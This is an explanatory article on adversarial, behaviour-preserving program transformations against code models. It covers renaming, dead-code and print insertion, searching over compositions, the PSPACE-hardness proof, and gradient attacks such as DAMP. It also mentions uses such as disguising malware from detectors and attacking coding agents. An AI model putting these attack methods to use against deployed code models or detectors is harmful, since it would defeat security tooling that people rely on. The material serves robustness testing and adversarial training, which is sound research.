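# Searching for combinations of adversarial program transformations

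## What is an adversarial change to a program, and what does combining several mean?

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes program code as input and performs a task such as naming a function, flagging duplicate files, or repairing a bug. An adversarial change rewrites the program without changing its behaviour, but turns the model's correct output into a wrong one. Renaming one variable is sometimes enough. An attacker can also combine several rewrites in the same program, and a model that gives the right output for each one alone may fail on the combination.

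Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, give a small case. The model is code2seq, a neural network that predicts a function's name from the structure of its code. For one Java function it predicts indexOfTarget, which is correct. Then someone adds logging statements, lines that only write messages to a record while the program runs. The function still computes the same result, but code2seq now predicts search. As errors go this is a mild one, since finding the index of a target is a kind of search. Still, the new lines had no bearing on what the function computes. (The conference version of the same work is Henkel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), so later papers cite it under either name.)

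### Why the limit is on behaviour and not on size

Research on adversarial examples developed largely around images. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker changes each one by less than a small bound, usually written ε. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the bound is there so that people still recognise the picture correctly when the classifier gets it wrong. For images, the size of a change is a usable guide to whether the meaning has changed, because a photograph of a cat with every pixel slightly altered is still a photograph of a cat.

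The size of a change to a program is a poor guide to its effect on the program's behaviour. Replacing `<` with `<=` adds one character and can break a program, while renaming every local variable may alter hundreds of characters and break nothing. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* that programs are discrete, so the method of adding faint noise to an image's pixels does not carry over to them. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, require that a change escape human attention and leave the program's behaviour the same. The first requirement is hard to meet. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* that rewrites of code are often plainly visible to a reader, so in practice the main constraint is that behaviour stays the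 same.

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines "unchanged behaviour" strictly. Two versions of a code base are equivalent if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same exception, produce the same externally visible effects, and either both halt or both run forever. An added print statement changes behaviour under this definition because it writes to the screen, and none of the paper's 14 rewrites inserts one. Srikant and colleagues do count added prints as harmless, and many other researchers insert them too.

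A model that changes its answer when names change is not always making a mistake, since names are evidence of what code does and human programmers rely on them too. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) accept this in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* and ask what happens when the names conflict with the code. In their tests of language models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, performance generally fell as names became uninformative and then misleading, and the outputs often shifted toward what the misleading names suggested. The effect was smaller when the model could work out the answer from nearby code without the name. So relying on names is partly reasonable, and the adversarial cases are those where the model follows the names instead of what the code does.

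### Families of transformation

A transformation is a rule that rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers and identifies 121 transformations, most of which belong to a few families.

Renaming is the most common adversarial change, used in 86.5% of the reviewed studies. The model code2vec labelled a Java sorting function `sort` with 98.54% probability. When Yefet and colleagues renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicted `contains` with 99.97% probability. Renaming is safe only if it changes every use of the name and nothing outside the function depends on that name. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict their standard renamings to names defined within the snippet and exclude cases where a program looks up names while it runs.

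The next most common change is inserting inert code, and 64.5% of studies insert code that never runs. Typical examples of inert code are a block under `if (false)` and a variable that nothing reads. When Yefet and colleagues added an unused integer called `upperhexdigits` to the same sorting function, code2vec predicted `escape` with a probability of 100%.

Control-flow rewrites, which 58% of the studies use, alter loops and conditions. For example, a rewrite may turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or swap the two branches of an if-else and negate its condition. These rewrites change the program's structure much more than renaming does. Rabin and colleagues explain this difference using the syntax tree, the branching structure a compiler builds when it parses code. Renaming changes only the labels on the tree's leaves, whereas exchanging one loop type for another removes and inserts nodes.

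Reordering swaps two neighbouring statements that are independent, meaning that neither uses what the other computes or decides whether the other runs. In the tree, two subtrees change places, and no nodes are added or removed. Yefet and colleagues left this family out because proving independence takes a deeper analysis of the program. Even simple-looking rules hold only under certain conditions. In Python, `a + b` equals `b + a` for numbers, but for text `+` joins two strings, so the order matters.

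### Sites and parameters: a running example

The Python function below returns the length of the longest unbroken run of 1s in a list. A code model has to predict the function's name from its body. The comments mark five places where a print statement could go, at the top of each indented block and on the line before `return`.

```python
def longest_run(bits):
    # place 1
    best = run = 0
    for bit in bits:
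        # place 2
        if bit == 1:
            # place 3
            run = run + 1
            best = max(best, run)
        else:
            # place 4
            run = 0
    # place 5
    return best
```

A site is a place in a program where a transformation can apply. This function has ten: three local names (`best`, `run` and `bit`), one loop, one if-else and the five print places. The name `bits` is not a site, because renaming it would cause an error for any caller that writes `longest_run(bits=...)`. The two lines under `if` are not a site for reordering, because the second uses the value of `run` that the first updates. Swapping them would give 0 instead of 1 for the list `[1]`. In this example, behaviour means the returned value and any exception, but not printed text. Callers always pass a list of 0s and 1s.

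After choosing a site, the attacker still has to choose details such as the new name for `best` or the message in an inserted print statement. Each of these details is a parameter of the transformation. (Programmers also call a function's inputs parameters, but "arguments" is clearer when discussing both.) Ramakrishnan and colleagues first apply transformations with the parameters left blank, which produces a program sketch, and then search for words to fill the blanks. In a sketch of the running example, a blank might replace every occurrence of `best`, and `print("____")` might appear at place 5.

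Srikant and colleagues make the same distinction between where to change a program and what to put there. Their toy function has two statements and five sites, two for renaming and three for adding print statements. Renaming the variable `b` to `world` and printing "set" at the end change the predicted name from `foo` to `delete`.

### Compositions and the k-adversary

A composition applies several transformations to a program in sequence, each to the output of the one before. If every step preserves behaviour, so does the whole chain. Mahmud and colleagues prove this for their rewrites using the transitivity of equivalence (if A behaves like B and B behaves like C, then A behaves like C). The proof depends on each rule preserving behaviour, and a rule that is unsafe in rare cases becomes a real risk when it runs at thousands of sites.

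One composition of length three renames `best` to `total`, renames `bit` to `order`, and then inserts a print statement at place 5. The function itself has the neutral name `f` because the model must predict its original name.

```python
def f(bits):
    total = run = 0
    for order in bits:
        if order == 1:
            run = run + 1
            total = max(total, run)
        else:
            run = 0
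    print("saved")
    return total
```

Another composition of length three keeps the old names but turns the `for` loop into a `while` loop, swaps the branches of the if-else, and then inserts a print at the top of the else-branch.

```python
def f(bits):
    best = run = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(bits):
        bit = bits[i]
        i = i + 1
        if bit != 1:
            run = 0
        else:
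            print("retry")
            run = run + 1
            best = max(best, run)
    return best
```

Both versions return the same result as the original. The first looks like a program that adds up orders and saves them. The second has a different structure but keeps its informative names.

The second version also shows why order matters. If the print had been inserted before the branches were swapped, it would now be above `run = 0`. The loop rewrite also created a local name, `i`, giving later steps a renaming site that the original function didn't have. *Capture the Flags* (2026) tests language-model agents on rewritten security challenges. Its combined transformation inserts loops, conditionals, functions and comments in that order, so that later steps can work on code that earlier steps added.

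Ramakrishnan and colleagues call an attacker who may apply a sequence of k transformations a k-adversary. The attacker's problem is to find

`max L(w, q(x), y)   over all q in Qᵏ`

Here x is the original program and y is the correct output, such as the name longest_run. The letter w stands for the model's weights, which training has fixed and the attacker cannot change. Q is the set of available transformations with their sites and parameters filled in, and Qᵏ is the set of all sequences of k of them. Applying one such sequence, q, to x produces the program q(x). The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's output on q(x) is compared with y. The maximum is the largest loss that any sequence in Qᵏ can produce.

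A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct output. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.51 when it is 0.6, and 1.61 when it is 0.2. At 0.6 the correct output is still the model's top choice, so a higher loss does not necessarily mean a wrong answer. Researchers therefore usually also report the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that the search turns wrong.

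The number k caps the attacker's strength, roughly as ε does for images, but papers count it differently, so "three changes" can mean three edited lines or several thousand. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use k for the number of transformations. Srikant and colleagues use it for the largest number of sites the attacker may change. Mahmud and colleagues draw three transformations per variant, and each one rewrites 70% of its sites in every file that the draw includes.

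### What the attacker can observe

Every attacker has the same objective, but how well they can pursue it depends on their access to the model. Even the ten sites in the running example, with a free choice of words, allow far too many compositions to try one by one.

An attacker with full access, which NIST calls white-box, can compute gradients. A gradient shows how much the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so the attacker can use it to estimate which replacement for `best` would do the most damage before trying any. Yefet and colleagues use this approach. NIST acknowledges that full access is a strong assumption, but says testers make it mainly to learn how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary.

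Other attackers can only run the model and see its output. Each run on a candidate program is a query, and the number of queries an attacker can make is the search budget. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can see partial progress. For example, a renaming that lowers the probability of longest_run from 0.9 to 0.6 has not changed the model's answer, but the attacker knows to keep the renaming and add other changes to it. NIST calls this a score-based attack.

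In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's final answer. The model outputs longest_run both before and after the renaming, so the attacker cannot tell whether the renaming was useful until some composition of transformations flips the answer. Coding agents are programs that let a language model edit a code base over many steps. With these agents, even a flip is hard to interpret, because the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical code.

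These levels overlap somewhat. Yefet and colleagues mention that an attacker without access to a model's internals can query the model, train an imitation on its answers, compute gradients on the imitation, and use the resulting programs against the original.

### Attackers, testers and trainers

An attacker needs only one successful combination of transformations. Srikant and colleagues give as examples a malicious program that a detector classifies as benign and open-source code that someone passes off as part of a company's proprietary code.

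Testers use the same transformations to check a model's output on new code without working out the right answer, which such a check normally requires. This method, called metamorphic testing, checks a relation between two outputs instead. For example, one can test a sine function without knowing any sines, since sin(x) must equal sin(π − x). Similarly, a code model should give the same output for a function and for its rewritten version, and if the outputs differ, the model has a fault. A tester can search for the worst composition, as an attacker would, or draw compositions at random and report the average. Mahmud and colleagues drew them at random, without any feedback from the agent, and measured drops of up to 6.7 percentage points in the share of software issues that agents resolved. They treat such figures as lower bounds, because an adversary who selected the worst variants could only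 do more damage.

People who train models place the attacker's problem inside their own:

`min over w of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max L(w, q(x), y) over all q in Qᵏ ]`

In adversarial training, the inner part finds a damaging composition for each training program, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the model does better on it. Each adjustment can change which composition is the worst, so the search has to run repeatedly during training, and trainers have to use an approximation that takes less compute.

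## How quickly does the number of combinations grow, and how hard is the search?

Attackers, testers and trainers all want to find the maximum over Qᵏ, but none of them can do it by trying every sequence. Qᵏ is large because three choices multiply: which transformations to apply and in what order, which sites to change, and which words to put in the blanks. Yefet and colleagues reject brute force for this reason.

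Infinitely many programs behave like the original, because one can always add another line that does nothing. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, design each transformation to preserve the program's behavior. The counts below cover only the programs that a fixed list of transformations can reach.

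### Three sources of growth

With |T| transformations available at every step, there are |T|ᵏ sequences of length k. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use eight transformations, including renaming local variables, inserting print statements and adding dead code. These give 64 sequences of length two and 8⁵ = 32,768 of length five. A model can process 32,768 versions of one function, but a test set of 10,000 functions would need about 328 million queries. This count does not include the choices of where to apply each transformation and which words to use in it.

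An attacker who changes k of a program's n sites can choose those sites in "n choose k" ways, ignoring order. For three sites, that gives 120 selections in a function with ten sites, 161,700 in a file with a hundred, and about 166 million in a code base with a thousand.

In small programs, the choice of words increases the number of combinations fastest. A vocabulary of V words can fill b blanks in Vᵇ ways, so each extra blank multiplies the count by V. With 10,000 words, three blanks can be filled in 10¹² ways.

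The toy function that Srikant and colleagues use has two statements and five sites. With a vocabulary of ten words, changing one site gives 5 × 10 = 50 candidates, and changing two gives 10 × 10² = 1,000, since there are ten pairs of sites. Across all five sites, each one either stays as it is or takes one of ten words, which makes 11⁵ = 161,051 candidates, including a few duplicates and name clashes.

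### Counting the running example

Suppose that every new name and every printed message in `longest_run` is one word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

The three local variables can be renamed in about 10,000³ = 10¹² ways. The loop can be a `for` or a `while`, and the branches can be in their original order or swapped, which gives 4 control-flow forms. Each of the five print places can stay empty or hold one of 10,000 messages, which gives 10,001⁵ ≈ 10²⁰ sets of inserted strings. Multiplying these gives about 4 × 10³² programs. Two variables cannot share a name, and a new name must not clash with `bits` or `max`, but these rules exclude only a tiny fraction of the programs.

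A cap on the number of changed sites helps a great deal at first:

| Sites changed | Candidate programs | Time at a million queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,002 | 0.08 seconds |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10⁹ | 47 minutes |
| 3 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 1.8 years |
| 4 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 22,000 years |
| any number | 4 × 10³² | about 10¹⁹ years |

Nearly all of this growth comes from the choice of words. With three changes, there are only 56 ways to choose three of the eight sites that take a word, but 10¹² ways to fill those three sites with words.

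In a large code base, the choice of sites can add more combinations than the choice of transformations. Mahmud and colleagues choose three transformations from a list of 14 and apply them in a fixed order, which gives only 364 possible sets. But there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose which 70% of the sites to rewrite in a single file with 100 candidate sites, and the numbers for separate files multiply.

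### When the count shrinks

Many sequences lead to the same program. For example, renaming `best` and then adding a print at place 5 gives the same result as doing these in the opposite order. Two transformations commute if their order never affects the result. Some transformations also have no further effect when repeated. Once a rule has turned every `for` loop into a `while` loop, running it again changes nothing.

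If all eight transformations commute and repeating one adds nothing, only the set of transformations used matters. There are 2⁸ = 256 such sets, including the empty one, however long the sequence is. If they commute but repeats matter, as when each use inserts another print statement, the count keeps growing with sequence length, but much more slowly than the number of sequences.

| Sequence length | Order and repeats matter | Only repeats matter | Neither matters |
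|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 512 | 120 | 92 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 792 | 218 |
| 10 | 1,073,741,824 | 19,448 | 255 |

These figures again count only kinds of transformation. Commuting doesn't reduce the number of words that can fill a blank, and the total of 4 × 10³² programs in the running example already excludes reorderings.

*XOXO* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI coding assistants, starts from the opposite assumption. Every transformation in it has an inverse, such as renaming `foo` to `bar` and then back again. It models sequences as a free group, in which a step cancels with its own inverse but no other simplification applies, so no two different transformations commute. Three transformations and their inverses then give 6 × 5⁴ = 3,750 distinct results after five steps with no cancellations. If the three commuted, there would be only 102. The free group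 overcounts for real programs, because renaming two different variables gives the same program in either order. It is still safe to use in a search because it never merges two sequences that might lead to different programs.

### When one transformation creates a site for another

Order matters most when one transformation produces the code that another needs. Among the eight transformations that Ramakrishnan and colleagues use, one adds a block of dead code under the condition `false`, and another replaces the constants `true` and `false` with longer expressions of the same value. The function `longest_run` contains neither constant, so the replacement rule has no site in it. Adding dead code creates one:

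```python
if False:
    spare = 1
```

The replacement rule can now rewrite the condition:

```python
if "cat" != "cat":
    spare = 1
```

In the opposite order, the replacement rule has nothing to change and the dead code keeps its plain `False`, so the same two transformations produce different programs depending on their order. The version with the comparison also has a new blank, the word that appears on both sides. With 10,000 words to choose from, this blank multiplies the number of candidates by 10,000.

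The `while` rewrite adds a local name, `i`, to the running example. If the attacker may also rename `i`, each `while` version has 10,000 variants, and the total rises from 4 × 10³² to about 2 × 10³⁶.

Programmers meet the same dependencies when they refactor, or restructure code without changing what it does. *Analysing refactoring dependencies using graph transformation* (Mens, Taentzer and Runge, 2007) examines nine proposed refactorings of a small network simulation. One of them moves a method that print servers and file servers both have into a shared parent class, which is possible only after three others have created the parent class and made the two copies of the method identical. Another pair works only if the programmer adds an argument to the method `print` before renaming it, because afterwards there is no method called `print` to change. One refactoring is independent of all the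 rest.

Two of the nine are incompatible with the move to the parent class. The other seven have 5,040 possible orders, but only 210 satisfy all the dependencies. So dependencies can remove sequences as well as add programs. In either case, the attacker cannot list all the sites at the start and has to look again after each step.

Compiler writers have a similar problem in choosing the order of optimisations. In *Practical Exhaustive Optimization Phase Order Exploration and Evaluation*, Kulkarni, Whalley and colleagues pruned the search space enough to evaluate every order for most of their test functions.

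### The proof that the general problem is PSPACE-hard

A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. Finding a name in a sorted list of 10³² entries takes about 107 comparisons, because each comparison rules out half of the remaining entries. The k-adversary's problem would be easy if some method could rule out compositions equally quickly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which makes such a method very unlikely for the general case.

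PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It contains NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Most researchers believe that PSPACE is strictly larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in PSPACE. We can prove that the k-adversary's problem is PSPACE-hard by translating a problem already known to be PSPACE-hard into a search for a damaging composition.

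The known problem concerns deterministic finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. An automaton reads a string one letter at a time, and its current state and the letter determine its next state. It accepts the string if it finishes in one of its accepting states. The problem is to decide, given several automata, whether there is a single string that all of them accept. *Coordinating "7 Billion Humans" is hard* (2024), a paper on the complexity of a programming game, credits Kozen with the proof that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is PSPACE-hard and lies in PSPACE.

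The shortest string that several automata all accept can be far longer than their total number of states. Take an automaton that cycles through three states, one step per letter, and accepts only in the last state. It accepts strings of length 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 and so on. A similar automaton with five states accepts lengths 4, 9, 14 and so on, so the shortest string that both accept has 14 letters. Adding similar automata with 2, 7, 11 and 13 states brings the total to only 41 states, but the shortest string that all six accept has 30,029 letters.

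Ramakrishnan and colleagues translate each letter into a transformation that rewrites values assigned in the program. Applying transformations in sequence then does the same job as reading a string. For the automata with three and five states, one can picture a program with two variables that nothing reads:

```python
def f(bits):
    s3 = 0   # current state of the three-state automaton
    s5 = 0   # current state of the five-state automaton
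    return len(bits)
```

The transformation for the letter "a" replaces each automaton's state number with the number of its next state. The function still returns the length of `bits`, so its behaviour is unchanged. After 14 steps the two lines are `s3 = 2` and `s5 = 4`, and both automata are in their accepting states. The loss is 1 when every value stands for an accepting state and 0 otherwise. A sequence of transformations therefore reaches a loss of 1 exactly when it spells a string that all the automata accept.

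The remaining step is to choose k. Together, m automata with n states each have at most nᵐ combinations of states. A shortest accepted string never reaches the same combination twice, because cutting out the letters in between would give a shorter accepted string. It therefore has fewer than nᵐ letters, and the proof sets k = nᵐ. A transformation that changes nothing fills the unused steps. The translation is quick because even a large k takes few digits to write down. For ten automata with ten states each, k is 10¹⁰, which has eleven digits.

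Order makes the problem harder here, as well as increasing the number of candidates. Fernau, Hoffmann and Wehar (2021), in *Finite Automata Intersection Non-Emptiness*, show that the problem drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete when all the automata are commutative, meaning that reading "ab" leads to the same state as reading "ba". Then only the number of times each letter occurs matters. Giving those counts is enough to prove that a common string exists, and they are short to write down even if the string is enormous. In the example with six cycles, the number 30,029 is enough.

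### Short sequences are easier in theory

The proof depends on exponentially long sequences, while experiments on code models often use three or five transformations. Fernau and colleagues note that if the length limit is written in unary, with one mark per step, the automata problem is also only NP-complete, because the string then cannot be longer than the description of the problem.

The same reasoning applies to the k-adversary. To prove that a composition can push the loss above a certain value, someone can list the k transformations with their sites and words. A checker then applies the transformations, runs the model once and reads off the loss. If this check takes polynomial time, the problem lies in NP.

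The check is that quick only if the sequence is short, the model runs in reasonable time and the program stays at a reasonable size. Program size needs its own limit because even a short sequence can produce a huge program. For example, a rule that wraps a block in an if-else and copies the block into both branches doubles the code each time, so forty applications would turn ten lines into about ten trillion.

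Because the problem is in NP, a successful attack is easy to verify, but it may still be hard to find. Membership in NP also doesn't provide a short proof that a model withstands every composition. A tester can show that a model is vulnerable by finding one damaging program, but a search that finds none after a million queries rules out only the programs tried.

Finding the best set of changes can be hard even when their order doesn't matter. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) prove that when an attacker may replace at most m parts of an input, finding the best replacements is NP-hard for a general classifier. Their proof is a reduction from the subset-sum problem, which is deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target. For example, suppose each replacement adds a fixed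 number to a classifier's hidden total, and the classifier fails only when that total exactly equals a target. If the numbers are 14, 27, 31, 46 and 58 and the target is 103, the solution is 14 + 31 + 58. The pair 46 + 58 misses the target by only one but shares just one number with the solution, so finding a near miss is little help in finding the solution.

This result concerns limits that can grow with the input. If k stays fixed at three, trying every combination takes polynomial time, so complexity theory counts the problem as easy. But M possible single changes give roughly Mᵏ combinations, and in the running example, three changes already give 5.6 × 10¹³ candidates. Fernau and colleagues' results suggest that no general shortcut exists. They show that the automata problem is W[1]-complete when the parameters are the number of automata and the length of the string. Under a standard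 assumption, this means that in any algorithm's running time, the exponent of the input size must depend on these parameters. Translating letters into transformations shows that the k-adversary's problem is hard in the same way, again with a specially built loss.

### What the theorems leave open about trained models

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare their result with one for image models, citing an NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) identifies flaws in that proof and corrects them. The problem for image models is to decide whether some permitted input can make a network produce an output within given limits, and it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. The program problem is in PSPACE rather than NP largely because it allows exponentially long sequences of transformations. With short sequences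 and the conditions above, it is also in NP.

The general results are more severe for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study how hard it is to decide whether any input makes a transformer encoder give a positive answer. No algorithm can always decide this for the idealised encoders common in theoretical work. With fixed-width arithmetic, which real computers use, the problem is decidable but in some cases still NEXPTIME-hard, well beyond NP-hard problems in the worst case. An attacker with a fixed k and a finite vocabulary does not face the undecidable version, because they could in principle try every candidate on a finite list.

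All of these are worst-case results, proved by constructing combinations of model, program and transformations that are hard to attack. In the PSPACE proof, the loss stays at 0 until every automaton accepts, so an attacker gets no sign of progress before then. By contrast, a trained code model usually outputs probabilities, which can change after a single renaming.

The size of the space is also a poor guide to how rare successful attacks are. If one program in a thousand fools the model, 3,000 random draws will find at least one about 95% of the time, whether the space holds a million programs or 4 × 10³². It is much harder to find the single worst program, which is the task that the k-adversary's maximum describes.

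Code also poses a practical difficulty that these theorems do not measure. Quiring and colleagues attack models that identify a program's author from features such as word frequencies and patterns in the syntax tree. Moving one variable declaration changes several features at once, and the attacker generally cannot control how much each one changes. Starting from a set of features that would fool the model is no easier, because there may be no valid program that has them.

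The difficulty of attacking a particular trained model depends heavily on interaction, which is the difference between a composition's effect and the effect expected from its parts separately. Without interaction, each change in the running example would add a fixed amount to the loss, so an attacker could test the 80,002 single changes one by one, keep the best option at each site, and get the program with the highest loss among all 4 × 10³². With strong interaction, as in the subset-sum example, the attacker may learn almost nothing about the best combination from those single tests.

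## How can gradients replace most of the enumeration?

Most of the candidate programs for `longest_run` differ only in the words that fill their blanks. An attacker who can compute gradients can estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary with one gradient calculation, instead of testing the words one at a time. The attacker still has to choose transformations and sites. Some methods enumerate both, while others also use gradients to choose the sites.

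The main methods date from 2019 to 2021, and researchers tested them on networks far smaller than current language models. The success rates they reported are now mostly of historical interest, but attacks published in 2026 use the same calculations.

### The gradient step for one name

Yefet and colleagues call their method DAMP, short for Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs. Training uses the gradient to adjust a network's weights to reduce the loss. DAMP keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, to find a change in the program that increases the loss.

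Gradients are hard to use on names because a network usually receives a name as its position in a vocabulary. For example, `best` might be word 4,217, and a small change to that position is meaningless because there is no word 4,217.1. DAMP therefore represents the name as a one-hot vector, a list with 1 for `best` and 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. The network multiplies this list by its table of embeddings, the numbers it uses to represent each word. The multiplication also works for fractions, such as 0.9 of `best` and 0.1 of `total`, so the loss has a gradient with an entry for every word.

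The attacker takes a step in the direction of that gradient:

`v′ = v + η · ∇L`

Here v is the one-hot vector of the current name, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to v, and η is the step size. The result, v′, is a blend of words and not a usable name, so DAMP renames the variable to the word with the largest entry in v′.

Suppose the gradient entries are −0.2 for `best`, 0.4 for `order` and 1.1 for `total`, and no other word has a higher entry. Replacing `best` with `total` should then raise the loss by about 1.1 − (−0.2) = 1.3. If the loss was 0.11, the estimated new loss is 1.41, which would lower the probability of longest_run from 0.9 to about 0.24. However, the gradient describes small changes around `best`, and swapping the whole word is a large change, so the true loss may be quite different. DAMP therefore runs the model on the renamed program to measure the true loss.

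If the new name doesn't change the model's answer, DAMP can compute a new gradient from that name and repeat the search. It can also try several of the highest-scoring names at each step. For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues tried the two best names, then the two best names found from each of those, for a total of at most six.

DAMP left 6% of code2vec's correct predictions unchanged, compared with 34.1% for randomly chosen names given the same number of trials. When the attacker added an unused variable instead of renaming an existing one, DAMP left 21.8% unchanged and random names left 54.9%. DAMP's advantage was smaller on GNN-FiLM, a network that predicts which variable belongs in a gap in C# code. Even with ten gradient steps, DAMP left 83.6% of the network's answers unchanged, compared with 95.6% for random letter changes.

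DAMP can also push a model towards a particular wrong answer by lowering the loss for that answer. A much simpler method beat DAMP's renaming for four of the ten labels tested. It counts which variable names occur mostly in training functions with the desired label, and uses the top one.

Yefet and colleagues limit DAMP to changing one name per program so that the new program stays close to the original, though they mention that an attacker could chain several changes.

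### Algorithm 1: enumerate the sketches, then fill the blanks

Ramakrishnan and colleagues extend the gradient step to compositions by splitting the search in two. They enumerate sequences of transformations, which gives program sketches with blanks, and use gradients only to fill the blanks. Written mostly in words, their Algorithm 1 is:

```
1  strongest = x
2  for every sequence of k transformations:
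3      sketch = x after the whole sequence, with the words left blank
4      candidate = sketch, filled with the words that raise the loss most
5      if candidate has a higher loss than strongest:  strongest = candidate
6  return strongest
```

Line 1 makes the original program the best candidate so far. Line 2 starts a loop over all sequences of k transformations.

Line 3 applies the sequence but leaves the words blank. The paper's tools pick the site within each transformation at random.

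Line 4 finds the most damaging words for those blanks. Doing this exactly would take 10⁸ queries for two blanks and 10,000 words, so the implementation approximates the search. It puts a different placeholder in each blank, runs the model once, and computes the gradient at each placeholder. If a blank occurs several times, it averages the gradient over the occurrences. It then takes a single step and picks the highest-scoring word for each blank, without giving two blanks the same word.

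Line 5 runs the model on the completed program and keeps the program if its loss is higher than the best candidate's so far. A poor estimate in line 4 can therefore weaken the attack but cannot exaggerate its strength. Line 6 returns the best program found.

There are 120 ways to choose which three of the ten sites in `longest_run` to change, so 120 sketches cover all 5.6 × 10¹³ candidates with exactly three changes. Each sketch needs one gradient calculation and one ordinary run to check the result. All 4 × 10³² programs come from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sketches.

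In exchange, the attacker gives up any guarantee of finding the maximum. The method fills all the blanks from one gradient, computed while every blank still holds a placeholder. If the message "saved" is harmful only when a variable is called `total`, a single step can't detect that.

### How much the gradient adds to each transformation

Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the effect of each transformation alone on two models that predict the names of Java functions, code2seq and seq2seq. Seq2seq is a general network that reads a program as a sequence of words. F1 scores compare the parts of the predicted name with the parts of the real one on a scale from 0 to 100. Without an attack, seq2seq scored 37.8 and code2seq scored 41.4. The table shows how many points each transformation took away, first with a random word in the blank and then with a word chosen using the gradient.

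| Transformation | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap in try/catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert a print | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename an argument | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Replace true or false | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
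| Unroll a while loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Gradient-chosen words usually did at least twice as much damage as random ones. Renaming a function argument lowered code2seq's score by 0.3 points with a random name and 4.7 points with a gradient-chosen one. The exception was renaming a field, a named value that belongs to an object, where the gradient gave no improvement on code2seq.

The most damaging transformation differs from program to program. An attacker who tried all eight on each function and kept the most damaging one lowered seq2seq's score by 14.5 points, compared with 9.4 for always using try/catch.

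Unrolling copies the body of a loop once in front of the loop. It has no blank, so its two columns are the same for each model. It had no effect on seq2seq by itself, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues remark that it made other attacks stronger when combined with them. This may be because a misleading name inside the loop appears more often after the body is copied. They give no figures for individual pairs, so the size of the interaction is unknown. If the interaction is real, an attacker who tested each transformation alone and dropped the ones that had no effect would have dropped unrolling.

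### The enumeration that remains

Algorithm 1 avoids enumerating words but still enumerates sequences of transformations. With k = 5 there are 32,768 sequences, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled only ten. For 20,000 test functions and code2seq, making the ten sets of sketches took 10 minutes, filling the blanks took two hours and evaluating the results took another hour. At that rate, all 32,768 sequences would take about 14 months.

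They also tried larger samples on a model they had trained to resist attacks. Its F1 score under attack was 29.7 with ten sequences, 28.5 with twenty and 27.4 with fifty. They conclude that the attack's strength levels off quickly. This is a good reason not to test a few dozen more random sequences. It is weaker evidence about the true maximum, because fifty sequences are about 0.15% of the total and the sample could easily miss a rare, much more damaging one.

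Five transformations did far more damage than one. The F1 score of seq2seq on one Java dataset fell from 37.8 to 23.3 with a single gradient-filled transformation and to 11.5 with five. But choosing words with gradients sometimes made up for using fewer transformations. For normally trained models, one gradient-filled transformation did more damage than five randomly filled ones in four of the eight model-dataset pairs.

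### Choosing the sites as well as the words

Picking a site at random wastes part of the attacker's budget if some sites matter more than others. Srikant and colleagues therefore use gradients to choose both. They write the changed program as

`P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u`

P is the original program as a list of one-hot vectors, one for each token (a name, keyword or symbol). Each entry of z is a switch that keeps the original token when it is 0 and replaces it with the token from u when it is 1. The constraints are that each switch is 0 or 1, that the attacker changes at most k sites, and that u holds exactly one vocabulary word for each position.

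With one switch for each of their toy function's five sites (`b`, `r` and the three print places), the choice z = (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) renames `b` and adds a print at the last place. If u holds `world` for the first site and `set` for the last, the formula gives 0 · `b` + 1 · `world` = `world` at the first site. At the second it gives 1 · `r` + 0 · (any word) = `r`. (In the paper, z has an entry for every token, so a variable that occurs twice has two entries that switch together.)

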